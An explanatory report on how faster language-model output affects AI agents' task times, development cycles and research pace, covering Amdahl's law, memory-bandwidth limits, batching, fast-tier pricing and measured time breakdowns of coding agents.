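# Faster AI output and the pace of research and development: what more tokens per second speeds up, and what limits the gain

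## From tokens per second to a finished product: the terms and the argument

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one small unit, or token, at a time. Engineers measure its speed in tokens per second. In 2026, several AI companies offer the same model at several times the speed for a higher price. They say this will shorten the time it takes to build software and do research.

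An ordinary AI service generates about 50 tokens per second. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a tier that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. If a team of programmers who do most of their work through such a model moves from 50 tokens per second to 750, each piece of text arrives in a fifteenth of the time. Because the team also waits for tests, colleagues and customers, the time to ship the product will fall by a smaller factor, which is harder to estimate.

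### The terms

A token is a unit of text from the model's fixed vocabulary. It may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so 50 tokens per second is about 37 words per second, already far faster than anyone can read. Faster output is therefore useful mostly for text that no person reads as it appears: the model's intermediate reasoning, its commands to other programs, and long stretches of code.

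Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one request receives from a model. The time to first token is the wait between sending the request and receiving the first token of the reply. The IETF's draft glossary *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026) includes in this wait the trip across the network, the queue at the provider and the model's processing of the prompt. The largest part can be the queue when the service is busy, or the processing when the prompt is long.

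Some published speeds include this wait and others don't. *Making agents fast*, by the software developer Alderson (2026), gives an illustrative request in which 1.6 seconds pass before the first token and 600 tokens then arrive over 6 seconds. Counted from the first token, the speed is 100 tokens per second. It is about 79 under Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, which has included the initial wait since 3 November 2026. For longer tasks, the same methodology excludes the time other programs take to run between requests. This is reasonable for comparing providers, but it means that even a speed measured on realistic work doesn't show how fast the whole task gets done.

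Total throughput is the number of tokens per second that a machine or data centre produces across all requests. A machine that serves 100 users at 50 tokens per second each has a total throughput of 5,000 tokens per second, but each user still receives only 50. Artificial Analysis reports total throughput and speed per user separately in its load tests of whole systems. A provider that runs more requests at once on a machine may increase its total throughput while slowing each user's output.

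An agent is a model that writes, runs tools and reads the results in a loop. A tool call is the model's written request for another program to do something, such as search a folder or run a test. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model sends it the instructions and everything that has happened so far. The model returns either a tool call or a final message. If it returns a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one job before it reports back.

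Suppose that customers of a web shop cannot log in if they type their email address with a capital letter, and a programmer tells an agent to fix it. The agent searches the code for the part that handles logins, opens that file, and then opens the file of tests for it. It runs the tests, and one fails. It edits the code so that capitals no longer matter and runs the tests again, and they all pass. It then runs a style checker, which reports a badly laid-out line. The agent corrects the line, runs the tests a last time and writes the programmer a short summary. That makes ten requests to the model and nine tool calls. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence. In a benchmark task of this kind at InfoQ, repairing one failing test takes about 10 to 15 rounds with the model and 12 to 17 tool calls.

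Suppose each of the ten replies in the example is 500 tokens long and begins after a one-second wait, and each of the three test runs takes 20 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, writing takes 100 seconds and the whole job takes 170. At 750 tokens per second, writing takes about 7 seconds and the whole job takes about 77. Making the model write fifteen times faster therefore makes the whole job a little over twice as fast.

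Cycle time, the elapsed time from deciding to make a change to having it in use, is longer than either figure. For the login bug, it runs from when somebody decides to fix the bug until customers can log in. In between, the programmer reads the agent's edit, a colleague approves it, and the company releases a new version of its site, say every Thursday. If the decision comes on a Monday, the cycle time is three days with either service, despite the 93 seconds saved. The time saved can matter more on a larger job. An agent that spends six hours writing would need 24 minutes at fifteen times the speed, so a programmer could look at the result before lunch, correct the instructions and start again the same day.

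### Four meanings of "faster AI"

People use "faster AI" to mean quicker output, more copies, cheaper tokens or more capable models, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

With faster output, a single request finishes sooner. This helps most when steps must happen in order. In the example, the agent could not fix the badly formatted line until the style checker reported it.

With more copies, a company runs ten agents at once, each at the old speed. Together they fix ten bugs in the time one agent takes to fix one, but each bug still takes 170 seconds. Total throughput has gone up tenfold, while output speed has not changed.

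When tokens get cheaper, a company can buy more for the same money, usually to run more copies of a model or let it reason for longer. Lower prices do not make a reply arrive sooner, and providers often offer discounts to customers who are willing to wait. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* records a 30% discount for work that may take up to two hours, a 40% discount for work that may take up to eight, and a surcharge for the fastest tier.

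A more capable model can finish sooner without writing any faster, because it may take fewer wrong turns and so write fewer tokens. The time spent writing is the number of tokens divided by the output speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the new model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took roughly 40 minutes of simulated time per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Equally skilled models can also take different amounts of time. When Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 58 of 63 runs, but the median run took 5.4 minutes with Fable 5.1 and 9.7 with Opus 5. These times are for whole tasks, so they depend on the number of tokens written and the time tools took as well as on output speed. The number of tokens can easily matter more than the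 speed. Alderson warns that a fast tier set to reason at maximum length will be vastly slower than a slow tier set to reason briefly.

### The argument for shorter cycles

The sellers of speed put the case briefly. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, writes for the chipmaker NVIDIA that faster generation can shorten the cycles in which coding agents edit, test and debug. According to OpenAI, its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and the fast tier is turning this into several rounds within a working day. Neither company supports its claim with a measured cycle time. Spelled out, the reasoning needs five premises:

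1. Output can become much faster than it is on an ordinary service.
2. Writing tokens takes up a large share of the time that the work needs.
3. The other steps can keep up with the faster output.
4. The people doing the work can afford the speed.
5. Rework does not use up the time saved.

If all five hold, faster output will shorten cycle times substantially. But each may hold only in part, so the argument would most likely fail because a fifteenfold gain in output speed shrinks along the way until it barely shortens the time to a finished product.

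The claim that output can become much faster has the best support. Besides OpenAI's tier, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) passed 1,000 tokens per second with a very large model on ordinary graphics chips. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a program that a model wrote in 1.5 seconds and lists ten ways to cut the time, including programming languages that need fewer tokens, shorter intermediate reasoning and chips with one model built into the circuits. The essay guesses that all ten together might cut the time to 10 milliseconds. That is speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on such a large speedup. The premise could still fail in practice if customers don't get the advertised speeds, and Alderson finds that providers' speeds vary a lot with the time of day and the load.

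The argument assumes that writing takes a large share of the time, which is false for jobs where an agent or its team spends most of the hours waiting for something else. In Alderson's example, a task takes 60 seconds, of which the model accounts for 24. The rest is spent starting up, using tools, and pausing and resuming for a human approval. Doubling the model's speed cuts the task to 48 seconds, a 25% gain in speed, and even instant output would leave 36 seconds. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

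Some of the other steps can speed up too. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* recounts that when the company moved from models that wrote about 65 tokens per second to one that wrote over 1,000, the handling of each request went from a minor delay to the bottleneck, and engineers worked to reduce it. But that was a software problem inside one company. A slow set of tests, a reviewer with a full inbox or an experiment that runs all night could each remain a bottleneck, and no provider of tokens can fix those. OpenAI's own example of the overnight batch doesn't make clear what takes all night. A faster model can deliver the results by noon if the time is spent on a model reading and writing, but it can't shorten the experiments themselves.

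Current price lists are mildly encouraging about affordability, since speed tends to rise by more than price. For example, OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol for twice the price. But agents can use many tokens, and the premise fails if the total surcharge exceeds the value of the hours saved, or if there is no fast capacity to buy. Xiaomi sold its fast service for two weeks, and only to approved applicants.

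Rework is the least visible of the five, because a team that generates code quickly looks productive until someone has to find the mistakes. The premise fails if people use the speed to produce bigger changes with more errors. AI Engineer's *Fast Models Need Slow Developers* (2026), an account of a talk by Sarah Chieng, traces the danger to habits that programmers formed while models were slow: asking for a whole feature in one enormous prompt, accepting a huge change, or keeping ten agents busy at once. Chieng advises using fast models for small changes, with a check after each one and a person steering. On this view, a team can gain from faster models, but only if it changes how it works.

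A team can also use faster output to do better work in the same cycle time. Alderson, in *What happens when coding agents stop feeling like dialup*, imagines an agent that makes five or ten attempts at a task in parallel, with a partly automatic evaluation picking the best. With slow models, a programmer would wait one to ten minutes for the options, which in Alderson's view interrupts the work too much. At 2,000 tokens per second, the programmer could hand over tasks about ten times as complicated and keep today's rhythm. Measuring only cycle time would miss this gain. The approach depends on the evaluation picking the right attempt.

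### Why the question matters for forecasts of AI

In most industries, a shorter development cycle is a convenience or a competitive edge. AI research is different because its product is also one of its tools. If AI helps researchers build a better or faster model sooner, that model can help them build the next one, and each gain may bring the next sooner.

A small example of this loop already exists. OpenAI used its internal models to improve the software that runs its models on NVIDIA's chips. Harris quotes an OpenAI executive who credits that work for the speed of Astra Ultrafast, a mode with up to eight times the standard output speed. Programmers can now use the faster model to work on the next improvement, but it is unclear how much sooner that improvement will come.

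Forecasters care so much about whether such gains compound because compounding would greatly shorten development times. Suppose a company needs twelve months to develop a new model. If AI makes its research 1.5 times as fast just once, every later model takes eight months. If each new model instead makes research 1.5 times as fast as it was with the previous model, development times fall from 12 months to 8, 5.3, 3.6 and so on, and even an infinite series of models would take only 36 months in total. No real company could keep this up, because some step that AI doesn't speed up would eventually limit the pace, or further improvements would get harder to find. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress largely because they disagree about when that will happen.

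Output speed matters in this dispute separately from intelligence. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* points out that future AI systems could think far faster than people without being much more intelligent, since physics doesn't limit thought to human speed. A laboratory staffed by such systems would get through a year of reasoning and programming in days. It would still have to test its ideas, and if each test took a week on a large computer cluster, faster thinking would not shorten the wait.

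## How fast models write, and what extra speed costs

Ordinary services write only about 50 tokens per second because chips fetch numbers from memory much more slowly than they can do arithmetic on them. A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. To write one token, a chip works through the weights, multiplying and adding. The processor has room for only a small part of them at a time, so the chip keeps the rest in nearby memory and reads them in piece by piece. For the next token, it has to read them all again. It can't work on both tokens during one reading because the first token is part of the input for the second.

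The minimum time per token is therefore the size of the model's weights divided by the memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. According to *Inference economics of language models*, from the research group Epoch AI, NVIDIA's H100 chip holds 80 GB and reads 3.3 TB per second, so reading its whole memory takes about 24 milliseconds. A model whose weights filled this memory could write at most 42 tokens per second for one request. A model half the size could write twice as fast, which is why the fastest services have often used small models.

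### Serving many users at once

The chip's processor is mostly idle while weights load. A provider can use that time by batching, or running many requests together. Once a weight loads, the chip can apply it to a hundred requests almost as quickly as to one, so each reading of the weights produces one token for every request in the batch.

Some of the work still grows with every request. The chip has to read a separate store of intermediate results for each user's text, called the KV cache, and it has to do each user's arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates these loads for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 GB. The rack reads 576 TB per second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. If each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, each extra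 user adds 0.5 milliseconds of reading per 1,000 tokens written, and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, including the work of processing prompts. The rack can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. With B users, everyone gets their 1,000 tokens after

max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds.

The formula gives these speeds:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the whole rack |
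|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 400 | 935 | 374,000 |
| 870 | 766 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 383 | 667,000 |

Up to about 870 users, a bigger batch raises total output a lot and slows each user's output a little. Beyond that, the processors are fully busy, and additional users only share the same total. A provider that wants cheap tokens will therefore run the rack near 870 users. To sell faster output, it must serve fewer users at once and recover the cost of the rack from fewer tokens. Going from 870 users down to 100 makes each user's output about 40% faster and each token about six times as expensive.

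The trade-off is worse for agents because they send long prompts. With 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, all the world's chips of this generation could have generated about 20 billion tokens per second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million at 128,000.

The speeds in the table are theoretical. When Epoch AI fitted its formula to 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, it found that real systems get about 30% of the nominal bandwidth and lose another 5 milliseconds per step to communication and scheduling. With those corrections, each of the 100 users in the table would get roughly 125 tokens per second instead of 1,090. A full rack, which a provider would use to serve tokens cheaply, loses much less because it spreads the fixed delay over many more users. Epoch AI's estimate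 of its best total throughput falls from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

### Ways around the memory limit

Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one reading of the weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, for example four. The large model then processes all four in a single pass, as it would a prompt, and computes its own token at each position. It keeps the predictions up to the first that differs from its own token, which it uses instead. If the first three predictions match, one pass produces four tokens. The method doesn't reduce capability, because the large model checks every token. Epoch AI found that it can double output speed without raising the cost. Epoch later estimated a threefold gain in the writing stage but a gain of only 1.6 to 2 times in total throughput, because the method doesn't speed up prompt processing. Checking the predictions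 uses processors that would otherwise be idle, so the method helps little on a rack that is already full.

A provider can also split the model over more chips, so that each chip holds a smaller share of the weights and they all read at the same time. But the chips have to combine their partial results many times per token, and each exchange has a fixed delay. Epoch AI puts this delay at 30 microseconds on a machine with H100 chips, even for a single byte. If a model needed 100 such exchanges per token, the delays would add up to 3 milliseconds and limit output to about 330 tokens per second, however many chips the provider used. Without the delay, a provider could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token. Epoch AI finds that, because of the delay, achievable speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of model size. Doubling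 the bandwidth therefore makes output only about 26% faster, and a model four times as large writes half as fast.

The third approach is to keep the weights in memory on the processor chip itself, which is far faster but holds much less. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 GB of this memory. The company's article *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) explains that the weights stay on the wafers while each token passes from one wafer to the next. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 would fill about a dozen wafers. NVIDIA has a similar product, the Groq 3 LPU. According to the newsletter article *The Token Economy Has a Speed Problem China Can’t Yet Solve*, this chip reads its memory at 150 TB per second, compared with 22 TB for NVIDIA's Rubin graphics chip, but it holds only 500 MB and has about a twenty-fifth of Rubin's computing power. A rack of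 256 LPUs holds 128 GB, so a trillion-weight model would need four racks. NVIDIA therefore proposes pairing the two kinds of chip, with the graphics chips processing prompts and the LPUs writing the output.

Fast memory makes models write faster, but each model then needs a lot of hardware. OpenAI uses Cerebras chips for some of its fastest services but still describes graphics chips as the cheapest source of tokens for general use.

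### The fast services of 2026

OpenAI's first very fast model, GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, trades capability for speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (12 February 2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. The model is a smaller version of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and at launch it handled only text. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Speed* calls it "less-capable". It doesn't run tests unless the user asks, so it finishes sooner, but a programmer may later lose some of the time saved looking for mistakes. OpenAI doesn't give the number of weights, so it's hard to tell how much of the speed comes from the chips and how much from the smaller model.

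GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, the 750-token tier that OpenAI previewed six months later, on 13 August, runs a full-sized model on the same kind of chips. Er reports that it completed GDPval, a set of professional office tasks, 5.6 times as fast as ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of quality. Cerebras sells the chips and ran the test itself, but the comparison is fair because the model and reasoning setting were the same. In another Cerebras test, Sol Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. That sevenfold gap can't be attributed to output speed alone, because these are different models and may reason at different lengths.

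In October OpenAI released a fast version of GPT-6.1 Sol. *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives its speed as up to 300 tokens per second in Codex, eight times the standard speed, and up to six times the standard speed in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. The Codex speed is less than half of what GPT-5.6 Sol reached in August, but OpenAI offered the August service only to a small group of customers. A provider with limited fast hardware has to choose between giving a few customers extreme speed and giving many customers a smaller increase, and OpenAI seems to have chosen differently in the two releases.

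The Chinese company Xiaomi has also offered a fast service, running it on ordinary graphics chips, though only as a short trial. This counts against the claim that Chinese providers need special low-latency chips to compete at the fast, expensive end of the market. *The Token Economy Has a Speed Problem China Can’t Yet Solve* argues that they have no other technical way to reach it.

Anthropic also sells extra speed, at a more modest level, through a fast mode in Claude Code that its documentation describes as having the same model quality at a higher price. Er's figures imply about 150 tokens per second for Claude Opus 4.8 in this mode. Anthropic distinguishes fast mode from a lower effort setting, which speeds up answers by having the model reason less and may make it worse at complex tasks. Users can combine the two.

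### Prices and access

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, has these rates for the GPT-6.2 models of November 2026, in dollars per million input and output tokens:

| Tier | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2 / $10 | $8 / $40 |
| Fast | $4 / $20 | $16 / $80 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $6 / $30 | $24 / $120 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $12 / $60 | $48 / $240 |

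Fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. That is better value than earlier in the year, when users of GPT-5.4 in Codex got 1.5 times the speed for twice the credits. But GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast costs six times the standard price and is up to six times as fast in the API, so its speed increases at most in proportion to the price.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects customers to accept steep premiums for speed. At the company's 2026 conference, he argued that the price can rise from a few dollars per million tokens to $150 as output speed rises from about 50 tokens per second to 800 and beyond. Astra Ultrafast already costs $120 at its introductory half price, and will cost $240 from March. It isn't clear yet how many customers will pay these prices, and the introductory discount suggests that OpenAI is still testing demand.

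Access has widened over the year. Codex-Spark started as a preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers and a few companies. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, all users of GPT-6 Astra have access to both Fast and Ultrafast mode. Some restrictions remain. Customers who need their data to stay in the European Union can use Ultrafast with GPT-6.1 Sol but not with GPT-6 Astra. In Codex, access depends on the customer's plan. Anthropic's fast mode isn't available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

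Customers who pay for a fast tier don't always get the extra speed. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, if a customer's traffic grows too quickly while the service is under strain, OpenAI may process some Fast requests at standard speed and charge the standard price for them. As a rule of thumb, a customer who already sends a million input tokens per minute should increase that by no more than half every 15 minutes. Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra comes with no contractual promise about response times. A company that starts a thousand fast agents at once for an urgent job could therefore find that many of them run at standard speed.

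### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Output speed on ordinary services has not improved at anything like that rate. OpenAI's multiples allow a rough comparison. If 750 tokens per second is 14 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard speed is about 54 tokens per second. If 300 is eight times the standard speed of GPT-6.1 Sol, it is about 38. These are "up to" figures from two different products, so the drop may not be real, but there is certainly no sign of a large rise. Over the same period, the price of Sol halved. GPT-5.6 Sol had a promotional price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens from 21 August, according to the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*, and GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 and $10.

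Providers can cut token prices in several ways without making output any faster for the individual user. A provider can run its hardware closer to capacity, which lowers the cost per token but slows output a little for everyone. It can also accept a lower margin. In July, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A price cut like this doesn't require the model to write any faster.

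Other improvements both save time and lower cost. A smaller model that reaches a score that used to need a large one costs less to run and writes faster. A model that needs fewer tokens for the same task also costs less and finishes sooner, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports this kind of saving for the newest models. A customer who doesn't need the best available model may get much more speed by moving to a smaller one than by paying for a fast tier.

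The price of speed could rise. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, though it calls these estimates highly uncertain. If that continues, capacity will run short, first for the long prompts that agents use. Fast services need more hardware per token than ordinary ones, so a provider short of chips has good reason to charge more for fast service or offer less of it.

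### When speed pays for itself

A fast tier is worth buying if

hours saved × value of an hour > extra token bill.

A fast tier's price multiple applies to everything the agent reads and writes. For example, an agent that writes for one hour at 50 tokens per second produces 180,000 output tokens. If it makes 300 requests, each carrying an average of 100,000 tokens of earlier history, it also rereads 30 million tokens. OpenAI has most of this history stored and charges a reduced rate for it, $0.10 per million tokens with GPT-6.2 Sol. If the job also has 300,000 tokens of new input, these cost $2.50 per million, including storage. At the standard price, Sol then costs $1.80 for output, $3.00 for history and $0.75 for new input, or $5.55 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much, $22.20. Rereading the history accounts for over half of each bill, and therefore over half of the extra charge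 for a fast tier.

We assume that Fast mode delivers its full 2.5 times the standard speed and Ultrafast delivers six times, the maximum for GPT-6.1 Sol in the API. Fast mode then cuts the hour of writing to 24 minutes, and Ultrafast cuts it to 10. The last two columns show how much an hour must be worth for a tier to pay for itself.

| Tier | Minutes saved | Extra bill, Sol | Extra bill, Astra | Break-even hour, Sol | Break-even hour, Astra |
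|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36 | $5.55 | $22.20 | $9 | $37 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February | 50 | $11.10 | $44.40 | $13 | $53 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March | 50 | $27.75 | $111.00 | $33 | $133 |

For a programmer whose time costs the company $100 an hour and who would otherwise sit and wait, every option in the table is worth buying except Astra Ultrafast at the March price. But this compares each tier with the standard service. For a team that already uses Fast mode, moving to Ultrafast saves only 14 more minutes, because there is less waiting time left to remove. From March, those minutes will cost $22.20 with Sol and $88.80 with Astra, or about $95 and $380 per hour saved.

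Time the agent spends running tests or other programs doesn't affect this calculation, because a fast tier doesn't shorten that time or add a charge for it. But the saved minutes are worth little if the finished work then waits for a weekly release.

The value of an hour also depends on what people do while they wait. A programmer who works on something else loses much less than $100 for each hour of the agent's time, though switching between tasks is itself disruptive. Er quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to switch. Running ten agents in parallel makes the extra bill ten times as large, but only one person is waiting. Er suggests using the fast tier for the few problems that most need a person's attention and the standard tier for routine tasks that can run in parallel.

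Heavy users will have to be selective about which work they run at faster speeds. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. If an engineer spent all of that at standard prices, moving the same work to a tier at six times the price would add $1,500 a day. With the engineer's time valued at $100 an hour, the faster output would have to save 15 hours a day to cover the increase. Fast mode, at twice the standard price, would add $300 a day and would have to save three hours.

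Extra speed is easier to justify in an emergency. If a web shop loses $10,000 for every hour it is offline, saving one minute is worth about $167, more than the whole extra bill for Astra Ultrafast in the example. OpenAI's own engineers use the fast tier to read logs and test explanations while a fault is still unfolding. An AI laboratory has to consider more than the price, because it could have used the chips that make its agents faster for experiments instead.

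## How much of an agent's working time is spent writing tokens

How much a fast tier shortens a task depends on how much of the task's time the agent spends writing tokens. In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, the blogger evnm traces the rule for calculating this to the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who stated it in 1967.

Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times as fast that part becomes, and S is how many times as fast the whole task becomes. For an agent, p is the share of time it spends writing tokens, and s is the factor by which its output speed increases. The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one, because the rest of the work still takes 1 − p and the writing now takes p/s.

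Suppose an agent spends 30 minutes of a 60-minute task writing tokens. At eight times the output speed, the writing takes 3.75 minutes and the whole task takes 33.75, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even with instant output, the other 30 minutes would remain, so the task could be at most twice as fast. In general, if writing takes a fraction p of the original time, faster output can speed up the task by at most a factor of 1/(1 − p). Writing would have to fill at least 87.5% of the original time for instant output to make a task eight times as fast.

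### Where the rest of the time goes

OpenAI estimates how long Codex-Spark needs for a benchmark task by adding up the time for writing the output, processing the prompt, running tools and network overhead. Faster output shortens only the writing time. Outside a benchmark, an agent may also have to wait for a person's permission.

An agent's prompts get longer as its history grows. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. At the median step, the model receives about 119,000 tokens that the provider has already processed and stored, plus 875 new ones, and writes only 214. The stored results cover 95.7% of all prompt tokens, which saves a lot of time. Most cases of missing results come after the user pauses to read and think, because the provider may have discarded the results by then.

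Codex waits an estimated 3.1 seconds for the first token at each step. Its average reply of 415 tokens then takes about 6.8 seconds to write at the median speed of 61 tokens per second. So roughly 30% of the time a user would attribute to the model writing is spent waiting for the first token.

Processing the prompt can take much longer when a provider runs short of memory. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a server with two H100 chips. With up to 15 agents at a time, the server reused stored results for 99% of the prompt tokens. With up to 20, the agents' histories no longer fitted in memory, and that share fell to 17%. Processing the prompt then took 2.2 seconds per request instead of 0.5, and output slowed from 30 tokens per second to 17.

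Network overhead includes the time each request takes to travel to the provider and the time the provider takes to handle it. Suppose this overhead is half a second and the reply is 214 tokens. At 65 tokens per second, writing the reply takes 3.3 seconds, so overhead is 13% of the total time. At 1,000 tokens per second, writing it takes 0.2 seconds, and overhead is 70% of the total.

OpenAI ran into this problem while preparing Codex-Spark. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that, from about November 2025, its engineers kept already tokenized text in memory, removed calls to intermediate services and sped up some safety checks. These changes cut the time to first token by close to 45%, but the overhead was still too large for the new model because the software reprocessed the entire conversation with every request.

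The engineers then built a connection that stays open for the whole job. The provider's software keeps the conversation in memory, so the agent sends only what is new, such as the result of a test. Some safety checks also cover only the new part, and billing for one request can run while the next is under way. OpenAI's launch page for Codex-Spark reports that the open connection and the other changes together cut overhead per round trip by 80%, overhead per token by 30% and time to first token by 50%. Yu and Nathan put the gain for whole agent loops at 40%. In the half-second example, an 80% cut would shorten a step at 1,000 tokens per second from 0.71 seconds to 0.31, saving more time than any further increase in output speed could.

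Tool calls vary far more in duration than replies do. An agent can read or edit a file in well under a second, while a build or a set of tests may take minutes or hours. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, calls longer than a minute make up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on software engineering tasks and found that tests took 73% of the time spent on shell commands with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% with GLM-4.7-Flash. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, *SPORK* (2026) reports a median tool call of 1.2 seconds, but one call in twenty takes 70 seconds or more.

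Some tool time is wasted. Alderson notes that many agents open a new shell for every command, and that a shell with a cluttered start-up file can take longer to open than the command takes to run. An agent may also start a separate process for each of several hundred thousand files, or repeatedly check whether a job has finished, with a fixed pause between checks, because nothing notifies it.

Time spent waiting for permission is harder to measure. Codex logs both how long a tool call takes from start to finish and how long the command itself runs. The gap between the two adds up to 78 of 418 hours in Zhu and colleagues' data, nearly a fifth. It is typically 0.13 seconds, but for one call in a hundred it is ten seconds or more. Zhu and colleagues suspect that these longer gaps come from commands waiting for approval. This can't be confirmed from the logs, because the gap also includes things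 like opening the shell.

### What the measurements show

In the same data, agents spent 2,783 hours answering their users' requests. The model accounts for 41% of that time and tools for about 60%, with a little overlap. If about 70% of the model's time is spent writing tokens, as the Codex figures suggest, writing takes a little under 30% of the total. By Amdahl's law, output eight times as fast would then make the work about 1.3 times as fast, and instant output would make it 1.4 times as fast. The developers were using agents to build and evaluate computer systems for research, so they may have run more long jobs than most programmers do.

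These totals depend heavily on a few very long requests. The median model time per request is 29 seconds, and the median tool time is only 0.3 seconds. A fast tier would therefore make most requests finish much sooner, but it would speed up the long requests far less, and those take up most of the hours. A developer who judged by most requests could reasonably think the agent had become several times as fast, and so overestimate the total time saved.

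In 144 runs, Zheng and colleagues found a similar share for the model, 40–45%, but most of the remaining time went on starting up (31–48% of the total) rather than on tools (13–24%). Most of the start-up time was spent preparing an isolated copy of the software environment, often several gigabytes. A company that keeps such environments ready would avoid much of this delay. Without start-up, the model's share rises to about 80% with Haiku and 65% with GLM.

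Yuan and colleagues found much higher shares. In their tests on five benchmarks, the model took 71–98% of the time, and it spent 91–99% of that time writing tokens. This must be partly because they ran mid-sized open models on their own server, where output was slow and no outside customers were competing for the chips. The share also depends on the task. *JS²* (2026) reports a model share of 99.87% on short programming exercises, because running a few lines of code takes almost no time. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) measured a system that answers questions by searching a large store of documents, and the search alone took 81–89% of the time.

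The last column of the table shows the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law if all of the model's time fell to zero. The maximum from writing tokens faster is lower, since the model's time usually also includes processing the prompt and waiting for the first token.

| Source | Work | Model's share of time | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Daily use of Claude Code and Codex | 41% | 1.7-fold |
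| Zheng and colleagues | Software engineering tasks, with start-up | 40–45% | 1.7 to 1.8-fold |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same tasks, without start-up | 65–80% | 2.9 to 5-fold |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five benchmarks with open models | 71–98% | 3.4 to 50-fold |
| *SPORK* | Web research and business databases | 63–84% | 2.7 to 6-fold |
| *JS²* | Web search | 60–72% | 2.5 to 3.5-fold |
| *JS²* | Short programming exercises | 99.87% | 770-fold |
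| *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* | Questions answered from a document store | 11–19% | 1.1 to 1.2-fold |

These shares vary too widely for a single value of p to describe all agents. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) argues that an application's bottleneck changes with the requests, the model, the tools and the hardware. Faster output changes it too. In the 60-minute example, writing takes half of the time at first but only 11% after the eightfold speedup. A breakdown measured at 50 tokens per second therefore overstates how much a customer who already gets 400 can still gain.

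All these figures exclude the time between requests, when the agent waits for its user. Over whole sessions, Zhu and colleagues attribute 64% of the time to the user and only 14.5% to the model, even with each pause capped at one hour.

### A bug that took 18 boots

In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, fixed a bug in the driver for an Intel graphics card that had made his login screen keep restarting. The driver had miscalculated where the card's usable memory ended and was allocating a small piece reserved for the card's compression hardware. The fix changed one line, so that the driver rounded a number down instead of up.

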